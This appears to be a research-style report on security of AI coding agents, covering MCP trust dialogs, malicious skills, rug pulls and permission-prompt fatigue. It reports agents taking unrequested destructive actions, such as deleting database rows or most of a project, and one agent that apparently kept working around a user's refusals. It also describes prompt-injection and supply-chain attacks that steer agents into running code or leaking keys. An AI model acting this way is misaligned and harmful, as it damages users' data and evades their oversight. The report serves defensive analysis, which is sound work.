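Anthropic declined to change the design, called the behaviour "expected", and raised no objection when OX said it would publish. According to OX, Anthropic regards the design as a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking input. The flyingpenguin post quotes a longer statement to the same effect and lists similar replies from other makers, including Cursor, which pointed out that its users must accept any edit to the configuration file. After OX's first report, Anthropic added a warning to its security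 policy to use local MCP adapters with caution.

Anthropic can reasonably argue that a kit for starting programs should start the program a developer names. Calling the result a secure default is harder to justify, because Flowise's developers knew about the risk, tried to contain it and failed. MCP's own security guidance requires a platform that offers one-click setup of a local server to first show the user the exact command, identify it as potentially dangerous and get approval. Following this guidance would have prevented the silent installation in Windsurf. It would not protect the operator of an exposed LangFlow server, because the attacker would see and approve the command.

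### A trusted folder and a stranger's branch

Programmers usually keep a project in a folder that they can switch between versions, called branches. An outside contributor proposes a change on their own branch, and the project's maintainer often switches the folder to that branch to review it.

When someone first starts Claude Code in a folder, it shows a dialog that begins "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (6 August 2026), from the cybersecurity training company Immersive Labs, describes a scenario in which a maintainer answers yes for their own project. Months later, they switch to a contributor's branch and open Claude Code to help review it. The branch contains a configuration file, .mcp.json, that names an MCP server, a program that Claude Code starts before the maintainer types anything, even if they aren't signed in.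 The program can then read the maintainer's passwords and keys.

Anthropic replied that this was "working as designed" and that trusting a folder covers its configuration and whatever the user later checks out into it, "including other branches". It compared this to VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, which doesn't ask again about new content in a trusted folder. It said a malicious branch was "outside the threat model of the trust prompt".

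Immersive Labs accepts that Anthropic described its rule correctly but thinks the rule is wrong, because trusting a project is different from trusting every branch that anyone proposes for it. Anthropic's rule suits everyday work, where a project changes constantly and most changes come from colleagues. It works much less well when a maintainer opens a stranger's branch to review it, because the contributor's program may run before the maintainer has decided whether the change is acceptable.

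The wording of the dialog makes the problem worse. *TrustFall*, a May report by another security firm, Adversa AI, found that Claude Code's earlier dialog had warned that .mcp.json could run code and had let the user trust a folder while keeping its MCP servers off. From version 2.1, the dialog no longer mentioned MCP. It said that Claude Code could read, edit and execute files "here", although an MCP server can reach files anywhere the user can. All four command-line agents that Adversa AI compared started a project's servers once the user accepted the folder.

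| Command-line agent | Does the dialog mention MCP? | Does it list the servers? | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Anthropic told Adversa AI that accepting the dialog is consent to the project's full configuration. But in 2025 it fixed an earlier flaw that let a project's servers start before the dialog appeared. OpenClaw's maintainers likewise distinguished plugins that load by themselves from plugins that users install on purpose.

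Adversa AI complained that users can't give informed consent to something the dialog leaves out, though it didn't dispute where Anthropic had drawn the boundary. It pointed to another setting that a project can request, which turns off permission prompts. When a project requests that setting, Claude Code shows a red warning and preselects "No, exit". Anthropic said that the two settings affect different parts of the product and that the red warning is an additional layer of defence. That may explain the engineering, but a user who sees a red warning for one setting and nothing for the other will probably assume that the second is harmless.

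### Asking again when the configuration changes

Immersive Labs proposed that trust should lapse when a project's executable configuration changes. When the user trusts a folder, Claude Code would compute a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the content does) of .mcp.json, the project's settings file and any similar files. It would recompute the hashes at each launch. If one differed, it would withdraw trust, name the changed file and ask the user to decide again.

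This would have interrupted the August attack, because the contributor's branch added a .mcp.json file. The maintainer would have learned which file had changed before anything ran. It would work equally well if an attacker took over a colleague's account and changed the configuration on the main branch.

Checking hashes of the configuration would not help someone who trusts a project that is malicious from the start, which is the case Adversa AI examined. An attacker could also leave the configuration alone and change what it starts. For example, if the entry makes Claude Code run a script kept elsewhere in the project, an attacker could replace the script in a branch and the hashes would still match. To catch this, Claude Code would have to hash every file the entry might use, and in some projects that means asking the user again after almost any change. The hashes also wouldn't reveal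 a hidden instruction in an ordinary document that the agent reads during the review.

Immersive Labs acknowledges that an attacker with access to the computer could alter the stored hashes, and that some users would click through the new prompts. The first problem is minor, since an attacker with that access has little need for the trick. How serious the second is depends on how many prompts there would be.

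The number varies with the project and with what Claude Code has stored. Suppose a maintainer reviews 20 branches in a month, returns to the main branch after each one, and opens Claude Code every time. Two of the branches change the configuration. The team also changes it once on the main branch, and the maintainer then reviews eight other branches that still have the old version.

- If Claude Code stores only the latest approved version, the maintainer gets one prompt for the team's change and two for each of the ten branches that differ, one on the way in and one on the way back. That makes 21.
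- If it remembers every version the maintainer has approved, it asks only about the team's change and the two new configurations, which makes 3.
- If it asked at every change of branch, whatever the branch contained, there would be 40.

If the makers build in a record of approved versions, the extra prompts in this example would be few enough that a maintainer might read them, and each would concern a real change. An old version would stay approved even if someone later found a flaw in it, but that seems a minor drawback. With that record, the proposal is better than the number of prompts first suggests.

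When a user chooses to always allow an MCP server, LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, saves a fingerprint of the server's definition. It asks the user again if the definition changes or if the server is used from a different copy of the project. LangChain keeps these approvals in the user's own settings, so a project can't approve its own servers.

### Claude Code's approval for project servers

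Anthropic's current documentation describes a safeguard that Immersive Labs' account doesn't mention. In an interactive session, Claude Code asks for approval before it uses a server from a project's .mcp.json file, in addition to asking whether the user trusts the folder. If this works as described, a maintainer who opens a stranger's branch that adds a new server should get a second chance to refuse.

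Immersive Labs saw no such prompt in August. The tester's settings may already have approved all project servers, or Anthropic may have changed the behaviour since. According to the *Claude Code Changelog* (2026), an earlier fault silently enabled every server in .mcp.json on the first run, until a version from 5 March fixed it.

Even when the prompt works, a project can bypass it. A project's settings file can approve the project's own servers. Claude Code ignores these approvals in a folder the user hasn't trusted, but the maintainer in this dispute trusted the folder months ago, so a hostile branch could add a settings file that approves its own server. Adversa AI demonstrated this kind of self-approval in May on a newly trusted project, and the documented rule still seems to allow it.

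One of the approval settings also identifies servers by name. If Claude Code checks only the name, a branch could keep the name of a server the maintainer already approved but change the program behind it. A fingerprint like LangChain's would prevent that.

The prompt also depends on someone being there to answer it. Claude Code loads project servers without asking in non-interactive runs, in programs built with Anthropic's Agent SDK and in some cloud sessions. Many teams run coding agents automatically on each proposed change. Adversa AI showed that a contributor's branch could start a program on such a system with no human involved and read whatever passwords and keys the system held. It advised keeping Claude Code off automated systems that handle changes proposed by outsiders.

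The separate approval helps protect a person at a keyboard from a simple attack. It doesn't change the rule Anthropic gave Immersive Labs, because a trusted folder can still supply its own approvals. Users who want a firmer limit can block particular servers in their settings or start Claude Code without the project's settings, but they have to know about the problem first.

### How other products ask

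VS Code introduced Workspace Trust in 2021. The feature asks whether the user trusts the people who wrote the code in a folder, because the editor can't determine whether code is malicious or where it came from. VS Code (2021) says the user is "smart" and knows whether the code came from their company, a friend or a stranger. That is a fair assumption when someone first downloads a project, but it becomes less reliable as other people add to the folder.

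By default, VS Code no longer asks users whether they trust a new folder when they open it. *Workspace Trust* describes how the folder instead opens in Restricted Mode, with a banner that lets the user grant trust later. Until then, users can read and edit files, but the editor blocks agents, terminals and anything else likely to run the project's code. This gives users time to look through the files before they decide. It is less helpful to someone who wants an agent to inspect a stranger's code, because they have to trust the folder before the agent will run.

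Anthropic's comparison with VS Code is accurate. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* confirms that MCP servers defined in a project inherit the trust given to its folder. Earlier VS Code documentation described a separate trust prompt the first time any MCP server started, so trusting a folder now covers more than it used to. For servers defined elsewhere, the editor can prompt the user again after a configuration change. Microsoft has built much of what Immersive Labs wants, but doesn't apply it to servers inside a trusted project.

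In a trusted folder, VS Code lets extensions and project tools run automatically, which is why Microsoft created Restricted Mode. Editors and agents therefore differ less than Immersive Labs suggests. It argues that the comparison fails because opening a file in an editor doesn't run it, while opening an agent in a project can run the project's code. But an agent does give a malicious project more ways to act, because it can also follow instructions in the project's text.

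In September 2025, the security company Oasis Security reported that Cursor, an AI code editor built from VS Code's source code, shipped with Workspace Trust turned off. A project could therefore define a task that ran as soon as a user opened its folder, without Cursor asking whether they trusted it. The user had agreed only to open the folder, whereas VS Code would have required them to grant trust before the task ran.

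Other makers let users do more before they trust a folder. In Zed, another code editor, every project starts restricted. IBM's *Workspace trust* describes a safe mode in Bob, the company's coding agent, for folders the user hasn't trusted. In this mode Bob still works, but it ignores the project's settings and MCP servers and asks before it runs any tool. This is close to the middle ground that Immersive Labs found missing in Claude Code, since a maintainer could have Bob review an unfamiliar project without starting its servers. But Bob also asks about trust only once per folder, so a maintainer who had already trusted the project would have to remember to withdraw that trust before reviewing a stranger's branch.

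When Microsoft began testing agent features in Windows 11 in November 2025, its warning was much clearer than a prompt to trust a folder. Microsoft left the features off by default, told people to understand the security implications before turning them on, and warned that hidden instructions in a document or on screen could make an agent leak data or install malware. But the warning appears when the user changes a general setting, long before any particular document arrives. Only an administrator can turn the features on, and the choice then applies to everyone who uses the computer, including people who never saw the warning.

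Several makers also tell users to inspect a project before trusting it. VS Code's security guide recommends opening unfamiliar projects in Restricted Mode and checking any configuration that can run programs, including the commands that start MCP servers. Mistral warns that the trust dialog in its coding agent, Vibe, doesn't analyse the project's files, and says users should review them themselves. To follow this advice, a user has to find the right files and recognise a harmful command among ordinary ones.

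## Whether a user can judge a tool before installing it

Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any others thoroughly. This assumes that users can either tell which sources deserve trust or check the files themselves.

### Inspecting one skill

A hypothetical skill called Tidy Minutes turns rough meeting notes into formatted minutes. Its SKILL.md file contains the agent's instructions for writing them. A helper script, make_doc.py, converts the text into a Word document. A house-style file is hosted on the author's website, and the agent downloads it every time the skill runs.

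The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) has a checklist for reviewing third-party skills. For Tidy Minutes, it implies roughly this work:

| Part | What the user has to check | What they need to know | What can change later |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL.md | Every instruction, any embedded commands, any tools it approves in advance, and whether its description is so broad that the agent loads it for unrelated tasks | Which commands are dangerous and how an agent will interpret the text | The author can publish new text |
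| make_doc.py | Which files it reads and writes, whether it contacts the internet or touches passwords, and which packages it installs | Python, and what each package does | Any package without a fixed version |
| House-style file | All of its text | How text from a website can redirect an agent | Everything, at any time |

A non-expert can read much of SKILL.md, because it is mostly plain English. But an author can hide instructions in comments that disappear when a website displays the formatted file.

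Reading the script requires programming knowledge, and the agent won't normally make up for a user's lack of it. Li and colleagues explain that the agent runs a skill's script and receives only the output, not the source code. If make_doc.py copied the user's keys while producing perfect minutes, the agent would receive only the finished document.

Users cannot tell by inspecting a skill before installation what the house-style file will later contain. The author could serve a list of fonts today and an instruction to attach private emails next month. Refusing every skill that downloads instructions would be sensible, but it would exclude many skills. Li and colleagues cite a survey in which about one in eight of 142,836 published skills referred to untrusted outside sources of instructions.

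Users who read all of a tool's instructions may still be unsure whether it is safe. *RUNTIMETICKETS* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) describes a skill that emails a report to a recipient the user has named. A malicious version adds one instruction to send the same recipient a file of credentials. A careful reader would probably notice that, but might not if the instruction said "supporting files" instead of mentioning credentials.

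The handbook also tells users to pin the version they reviewed and repeat the review after every update. Security researchers in one study needed 15 to 30 minutes to review each skill. At that speed, someone with ten skills that each change once a month would spend 2.5 to 5 hours a month on reviews.

### How far expert inspection gets

That timing comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*. They collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and kept 31,132 after removing duplicates, very short files, non-English skills and those whose source had disappeared. A pattern-matching scanner and a set of language-model filters flagged 12,847 as suspicious. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then classified each one.

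The process flagged 26.1% of the skills as having at least one vulnerability. About half of these, 12.8% of all skills, showed only poor practice, such as using a package without fixing its version. Another 8.1% were ambiguous, and 5.2% had patterns that the paper considers likely signs of malice. The last label is probably too strong, because a manual review of the 87 riskiest skills found clear signs of malicious intent in only 23. Gao and colleagues cite a separate study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about one in 630.

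Two researchers with penetration testing experience examined 200 skills by hand to measure the detector's errors. The detector caught 52 of the 63 skills they judged vulnerable and wrongly flagged 8 others. The researchers had initially disagreed on 34 of the 200, mostly where the same code could be a legitimate feature or an attack. If two specialists disagree this often with the full source code and an agreed list of patterns, it's unrealistic to expect a non-expert to judge from a listing page whether a skill is vulnerable.

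### People choosing tools

In *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this directly. They built a mock marketplace of 13 MCP servers, four of them malicious, and asked 20 people to choose servers for a travel-planning agent. Fifteen chose at least one malicious server. Participants picked about three servers each, and three random picks would include a malicious one 71% of the time, so they did no better than chance. They had not been warned about malicious servers, though, and one participant described concentrating on what the servers could do.

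The researchers then revealed that four servers were malicious and asked participants to find them. Eight found none, and one found all four. The six participants with a security role did better, making 13 of 24 possible correct identifications, while the other fourteen made 10 of 56.

Most of the participants were developers, researchers or students with some technical experience. Only two had no technical experience, and neither found a malicious server. Two people are far too few to show how non-experts would do, although non-experts would probably not do better than the developers.

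Researchers have tested how well phone users understand Android permissions, but no published study appears to have tested how well a sizeable group of non-expert users chooses agent tools. Liu and colleagues list user studies of trust as future work. *Are You Sure?* (2026) examines a related question, whether people notice when an agent is deceiving them. In its basic test, only 8.6% of participants perceived a risk, and professionals working in their own field did worse than general users. The paper's explanation is that the professionals checked the quality of the agent's work but trusted the way it worked.

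### Names, descriptions and popularity

Users who don't read a tool's code have to rely on its listing, and an attacker can choose the name and write the description of a malicious tool. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that malicious skills on the ClawHub marketplace often had professional documentation and harmless-looking names.

Honest authors also write inaccurate descriptions. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare 19,200 tool descriptions with the code behind them and found that 9.93% didn't match. Many of these tools did less than their descriptions claimed. The more worrying type does what its description says but also does something undisclosed, such as a file search that uploads the user's query to a remote server. Song and colleagues point out that an application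 can also show users a simplified description while giving the model the full one, including any hidden instructions.

A repository's star count gives users some information about a skill's security. Liu and colleagues found vulnerabilities in 35.2% of skills from repositories with more than 100 stars, against 46.1% for less popular ones. Both figures exceed the overall rate of 26.1%, probably because they come from a smaller sample that deliberately included more risky skills. Even so, a popular skill in that sample had roughly a one-in-three chance of being flagged. Recent updates made no significant difference.

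Most skills have no such record. Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *After the Party* that 77.86% of the 65,175 skills listed on ClawHub in June had neither a star nor a comment. Every listing has a download total, but attackers can raise it with automated accounts. Li and colleagues report that one malicious skill reached the top of its category this way before anyone discovered it.

Safety labels can also mislead. Song and colleagues submitted a server with simulated malicious behaviour to three real marketplaces and explained what it was in its documentation. All three accepted it, and one, Glama, labelled it "safe to use". Fourteen of the 20 participants said that star ratings, verified icons and similar assurances increased their trust.

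### One approval, many later versions

Suppose the user reads all of Tidy Minutes, understands it and correctly decides that it is safe. Li and colleagues give three reasons why that decision covers more than the user checked:

- It lasts. The user doesn't approve the skill again in later sessions.
- It doesn't distinguish between actions. Approving a skill for writing minutes also lets it direct the agent to delete files or send messages, within whatever limits the platform sets.
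- It belongs to the skill's identity, not to a particular version. If the author changes the instructions, the new text inherits the old approval.

The "consent gap" is the difference between what users think they are approving and what a skill can then do. In December 2025, researchers at the security company Cato Networks demonstrated this gap with a skill that claimed to make GIF images. Once the user had approved it, the skill downloaded and ran ransomware without asking for further approval.

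In a "rug pull", an author offers a useful tool, waits for people to install it and then makes it malicious. Someone who takes over an honest author's account can do the same. Some common commands for starting MCP servers make this easy because they download a fresh copy each time, so users may run new code without choosing to update. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, states that current clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. This claim is too broad, because LangChain's saved approvals lapse when a definition changes, but products without a similar check do have this weakness.

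Keeping a tool at one version helps with files on the user's own computer, but it delays security fixes. It can't stop the house-style file or a remote server from changing. *ProbeID* (2026) reports an experiment that sent identical requests at intervals to tools on 16 MCP servers. From day 22 onward, seven tools behaved differently than they had on the first day, although every server's recorded version number had stayed the same. Nobody established whether any of these changes was malicious.

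MCP tools change often, and most of the changes are probably ordinary development. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that later releases of MCP servers had modified 32.5% of their original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. If a platform prompted users about every change, most of the prompts would probably be about harmless changes.

### Whether the agent notices

*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models refuse to follow harmful instructions that a user has missed, using 91 malicious tasks and 50 harmless ones. In each malicious task, the user made an ordinary request, such as editing a document, and an installed skill presented a harmful step as part of the normal work. Ten of the malicious skills came from ClawHub, and the researchers made the other 81 by adding attacks to popular skills. They ran all the tasks in a sandbox and decided in advance what would count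 as a successful attack.

They gave each model a basic set of tools, and also ran some models inside an agent platform.

| Model | Attacks carried out with basic tools (of 91) | Attacks carried out in a platform (of 91) | Attacks refused in the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 75 | Not tested | Not tested |
| GLM 5.1 | 73 | Unreliable result | Unreliable result |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 58 | Not tested | Not tested |
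| GPT-5.3 Codex | 55 | 54 (Codex CLI) | 2 |
| Tencent HY3 Preview | 48 | Unreliable result | Unreliable result |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 43 | 64 (Codex CLI) | 2 |
| Claude Haiku | 27 | 72 (Claude Code) | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 | 33 (Claude Code) | 56 |

The unreliable results come from OpenClaw, which was unstable with the models tested. A low number in the second column doesn't always mean a model was careful. With basic tools, for example, Claude Haiku refused only one attack, and 56 of its runs were inconclusive. In Claude Code, it reached more of the harmful steps and carried out most of them. Sonnet also carried out more attacks there, but it refused far more than any other model. Newer models may do better.

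Attacks that changed settings or connected services were among the most successful, because they looked like normal setup. The 91 tasks cover many kinds of harm evenly, regardless of how common each is in a marketplace, so these results are weak evidence about the risk from a skill chosen at random.

Models did much better when they only had to review a skill. GPT-5.4-mini read the same skills before anything ran and flagged 80 of the 91 malicious ones and only 2 of the 50 harmless ones. The researchers used their knowledge of likely attacks to write its instructions, so the score may overstate its ability. Still, a non-expert would probably be safer asking a model for a separate review than relying on the agent to notice problems while it works.

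However, an earlier review can mislead an agent. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) reports tests in which four of five models refused all 401 requests to install something harmful, and the fifth accepted 22. When an earlier skill had signaled approval, the models accepted between 25% and 100% of the same requests.

### The case for relying on reputation

People install ordinary desktop programs without reading the code, though these programs often have the same access to the user's files as a local MCP server. Users rely instead on the publisher's name, other people's experience and the publisher's interest in keeping its customers. Defenders of the current arrangement can fairly ask why agent tools should need a stricter standard, especially if only one in 630 skills is confirmed to be malicious.

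Reputation can also settle questions that reading the code can't. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) notes that the same capability may be legitimate or unacceptable depending on who wrote the skill, what they disclosed and how much authority the agent has. For example, a backup tool has to copy private files somewhere, so whether it is acceptable depends heavily on whose server receives them.

For popular services, users can often choose a tool from a company they already deal with. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) randomly sampled 20 MCP servers from a list of the most popular and found that the service providers maintained 12 of them. Someone who already keeps their files with a company takes on little extra risk of deliberate theft by installing that company's server, but the server can still pass on a hostile document that a stranger has shared.

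This works much less well for the thousands of small skills by individuals. More than half of the 5,326 authors in Liu and colleagues' data had fewer than ten followers, so most users would not recognize the author's name. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) recommends simpler rules, such as using only ClawHub, installing a scanner called Skill Vetter, and being suspicious of exaggerated claims or needless requests for access, like a timer that wants the camera. These rules are easy to follow and would catch careless attackers. But malicious skills have reached ClawHub, and Skill Vetter is also a ClawHub download that the user has to trust first.

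Some users avoid the problem by limiting what any tool could reach. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) found that OpenClaw users tended to describe risk in terms of access, which they set during setup. One user ran OpenClaw on a rented server to keep it away from their files. This takes some technical skill, but it protects those files even if the user later misjudges a tool.

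## Whether users can judge actions one at a time

A user who misjudges a tool at installation may still be able to stop it by refusing a permission prompt. Because a prompt concerns a single action, it should be easier to answer than a question about everything a tool might do. Most research on these prompts is about developers, but one experiment, from August 2026, excluded people who work in the software industry.

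### What a permission prompt asks the user to know

Claude Code originally asked users to approve every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default "purposefully conservative". The user can allow a command once, allow similar commands from then on, or refuse.

Suppose the agent asks to run a script during the calendar errand. The prompt typically shows little more than the command. To decide well, the user needs to know what the script will do to their files and accounts, and whether the errand requires it. They also need to know whether the script stems from their own request or from a stranger's invitation, and whether they could undo the result.

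Even the command can be hard to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an approval prompt that Codex displayed after a user had told it to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a dense line of shell code to check that the file existed, replace the word and search the file afterwards. It also included an option to turn off future prompts for "sed -i", the editing command involved, which can change any file the user can. Short commands are no easier to judge, since one like "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

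Sometimes the information a user needs to judge an action lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already approved this recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so the approval prompt doesn't show that sending the file would break the user's own restriction.

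### How often people approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because if one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of prompts. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks the rate is high enough to suggest that many people approve prompts by reflex.

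Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they wanted. But rejecting a plan usually has little to do with security. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The contrast between 3% and 39% therefore shows that people will refuse an agent when they can see that something is wrong, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would recognise a dangerous command.

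Many users have also chosen to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. About 62% had turned prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even new users approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give the agent more freedom.

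### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

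The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's auto mode uses a separate model, called a classifier, to check each action before it runs. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and that the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
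|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring both a person and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. People caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, so they were weak as a backup as well as a first check.

Testers also got worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The drop looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many permission prompts, but fatigue doesn't explain why testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts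 may have been the ones who clicked fastest to begin with.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the comparison. The testers had none of their own files at risk and could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. The experiment counted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the testers or the classifier would have blocked harmless work, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic built the classifier, paid for the comparison and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It also advertised that teams using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes.

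Simon Willison, who often writes about prompt injection, readily agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. He wants more independent confirmation of the classifier's results, though. He also quotes the caption of Anthropic's chart, which calls the testers "paid developers". The 13.6% figure therefore comes from people who could probably read a shell command. Non-experts might do worse with the same prompts, but nobody has measured this.

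Anthropic's data from real use suggest the same. From May to June 2026, the company examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real work and real losses. However, users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

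### What developers say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Many used shortcuts, such as checking only which file the request named.

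These shortcuts are often sensible. About three-quarters of respondents looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and nearly two-thirds did so for unexpected ones. One interviewee described an agent that had asked to delete the computer's C drive, and said they preferred to do any justified deletion by hand. Prompts can work when the danger is obvious and the person is paying attention.

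Users find it hard to stay attentive, though. A third of respondents admitted becoming less careful over time, and the true share may be higher. One interviewee called reading and approving each request "exhausting". Another complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which defeated the point of working faster. A third interviewee stopped caring once the requests began to look alike. Deadlines had a similar effect, so people may keep approving requests because they are in a hurry as much as because they are tired or trust the system. Salerno and colleagues warn against systems that learn from past approvals, because they could treat approvals given out of fatigue as lasting preferences.

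The effect of refusing a request can also be unclear. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. Refusing one command doesn't show whether the user objects to that command or to the whole approach.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference too small to be reliable. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code won't necessarily catch the damage.

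About 70% of developers who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. The finding suggests that general warnings about dangers are unlikely to make users read prompts, though it doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless.

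Both surveys rely on what volunteers say about themselves. Records of actual behaviour are available for a related task, reviewing code that agents submit to software projects. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers' approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenth of their experience with agents' submissions. The submissions hadn't become smaller, and approval of code by human authors fell over the same period. Some reviewers may have learned that the agents' work was reliable, but the records can't distinguish growing trust from growing inattention. The study also concerns finished code, which people can examine at leisure.

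### When approval fails

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which coding agents had damaged, lost or leaked files, or had a flaw that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned off prompts or approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision, with some reports involving both.

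When prompts are frequent and hard to understand, people get little from reading them and turn them off. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Some platforms run commands in a sandbox and, whenever a command fails, ask the user whether to retry it outside the sandbox. After enough of these requests, people turn off the sandbox too.

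User review was seldom the only weakness. The model's behavior contributed to the incidents in 168 reports, for example by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive, and weaknesses in the platform's safeguards contributed in 218. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described at least some permanent loss.

The reports are good evidence of how approval fails, but not of how often it fails. People post online when an agent wipes their files, but rarely when they refuse a bad command. Most of the reports came from technical forums and code repositories, so they mainly reflect developers' experience.

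Zhong and colleagues propose asking users about effects instead of commands. Their system, YoloFS, lets the agent work on files but holds back its changes until the user has seen what it added, modified or deleted. It interrupts the user only for actions that can't be undone, such as reading a secret key, and names the file involved. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as without it and needed fewer decisions from the user. A non-expert would find "this will delete your holiday photos" easier to judge than a line of shell code, but might still miss one bad change in a list of two hundred.

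### Prompts that explain the consequence

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information improves decisions. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four designs. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. The first design briefly described the action, and the second and third each added information. The fourth presented the same facts as the third, but opened with the user's original restriction and stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending action.

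| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information seems to have helped considerably, with a small loss of legitimate work. It is less certain that reorganising the information helped, because the difference between the last two designs could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either design, so a one-sentence summary may not capture a complicated history. *Are You Sure?* similarly recommends warnings that interrupt people and are quick to check.

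The better prompts took about twice as long to answer as the simplest one. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. At 33 seconds each, a hundred decisions would take 55 minutes, and few people would keep that up. So detailed prompts are practical only if the platform asks rarely, and something else has to handle the routine actions.

### Supervising an agent without a software background

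*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports results from 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry. In the experiment, each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were needed for the user's requests and 7 were overreach, meaning that they went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants read descriptions of the actions, such as "Read your recent bank transactions", instead of technical names.

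Yan compared three designs. In one, participants approved or denied every action. In another, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. In the third, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

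| | Approve every action | Model refers doubtful actions | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
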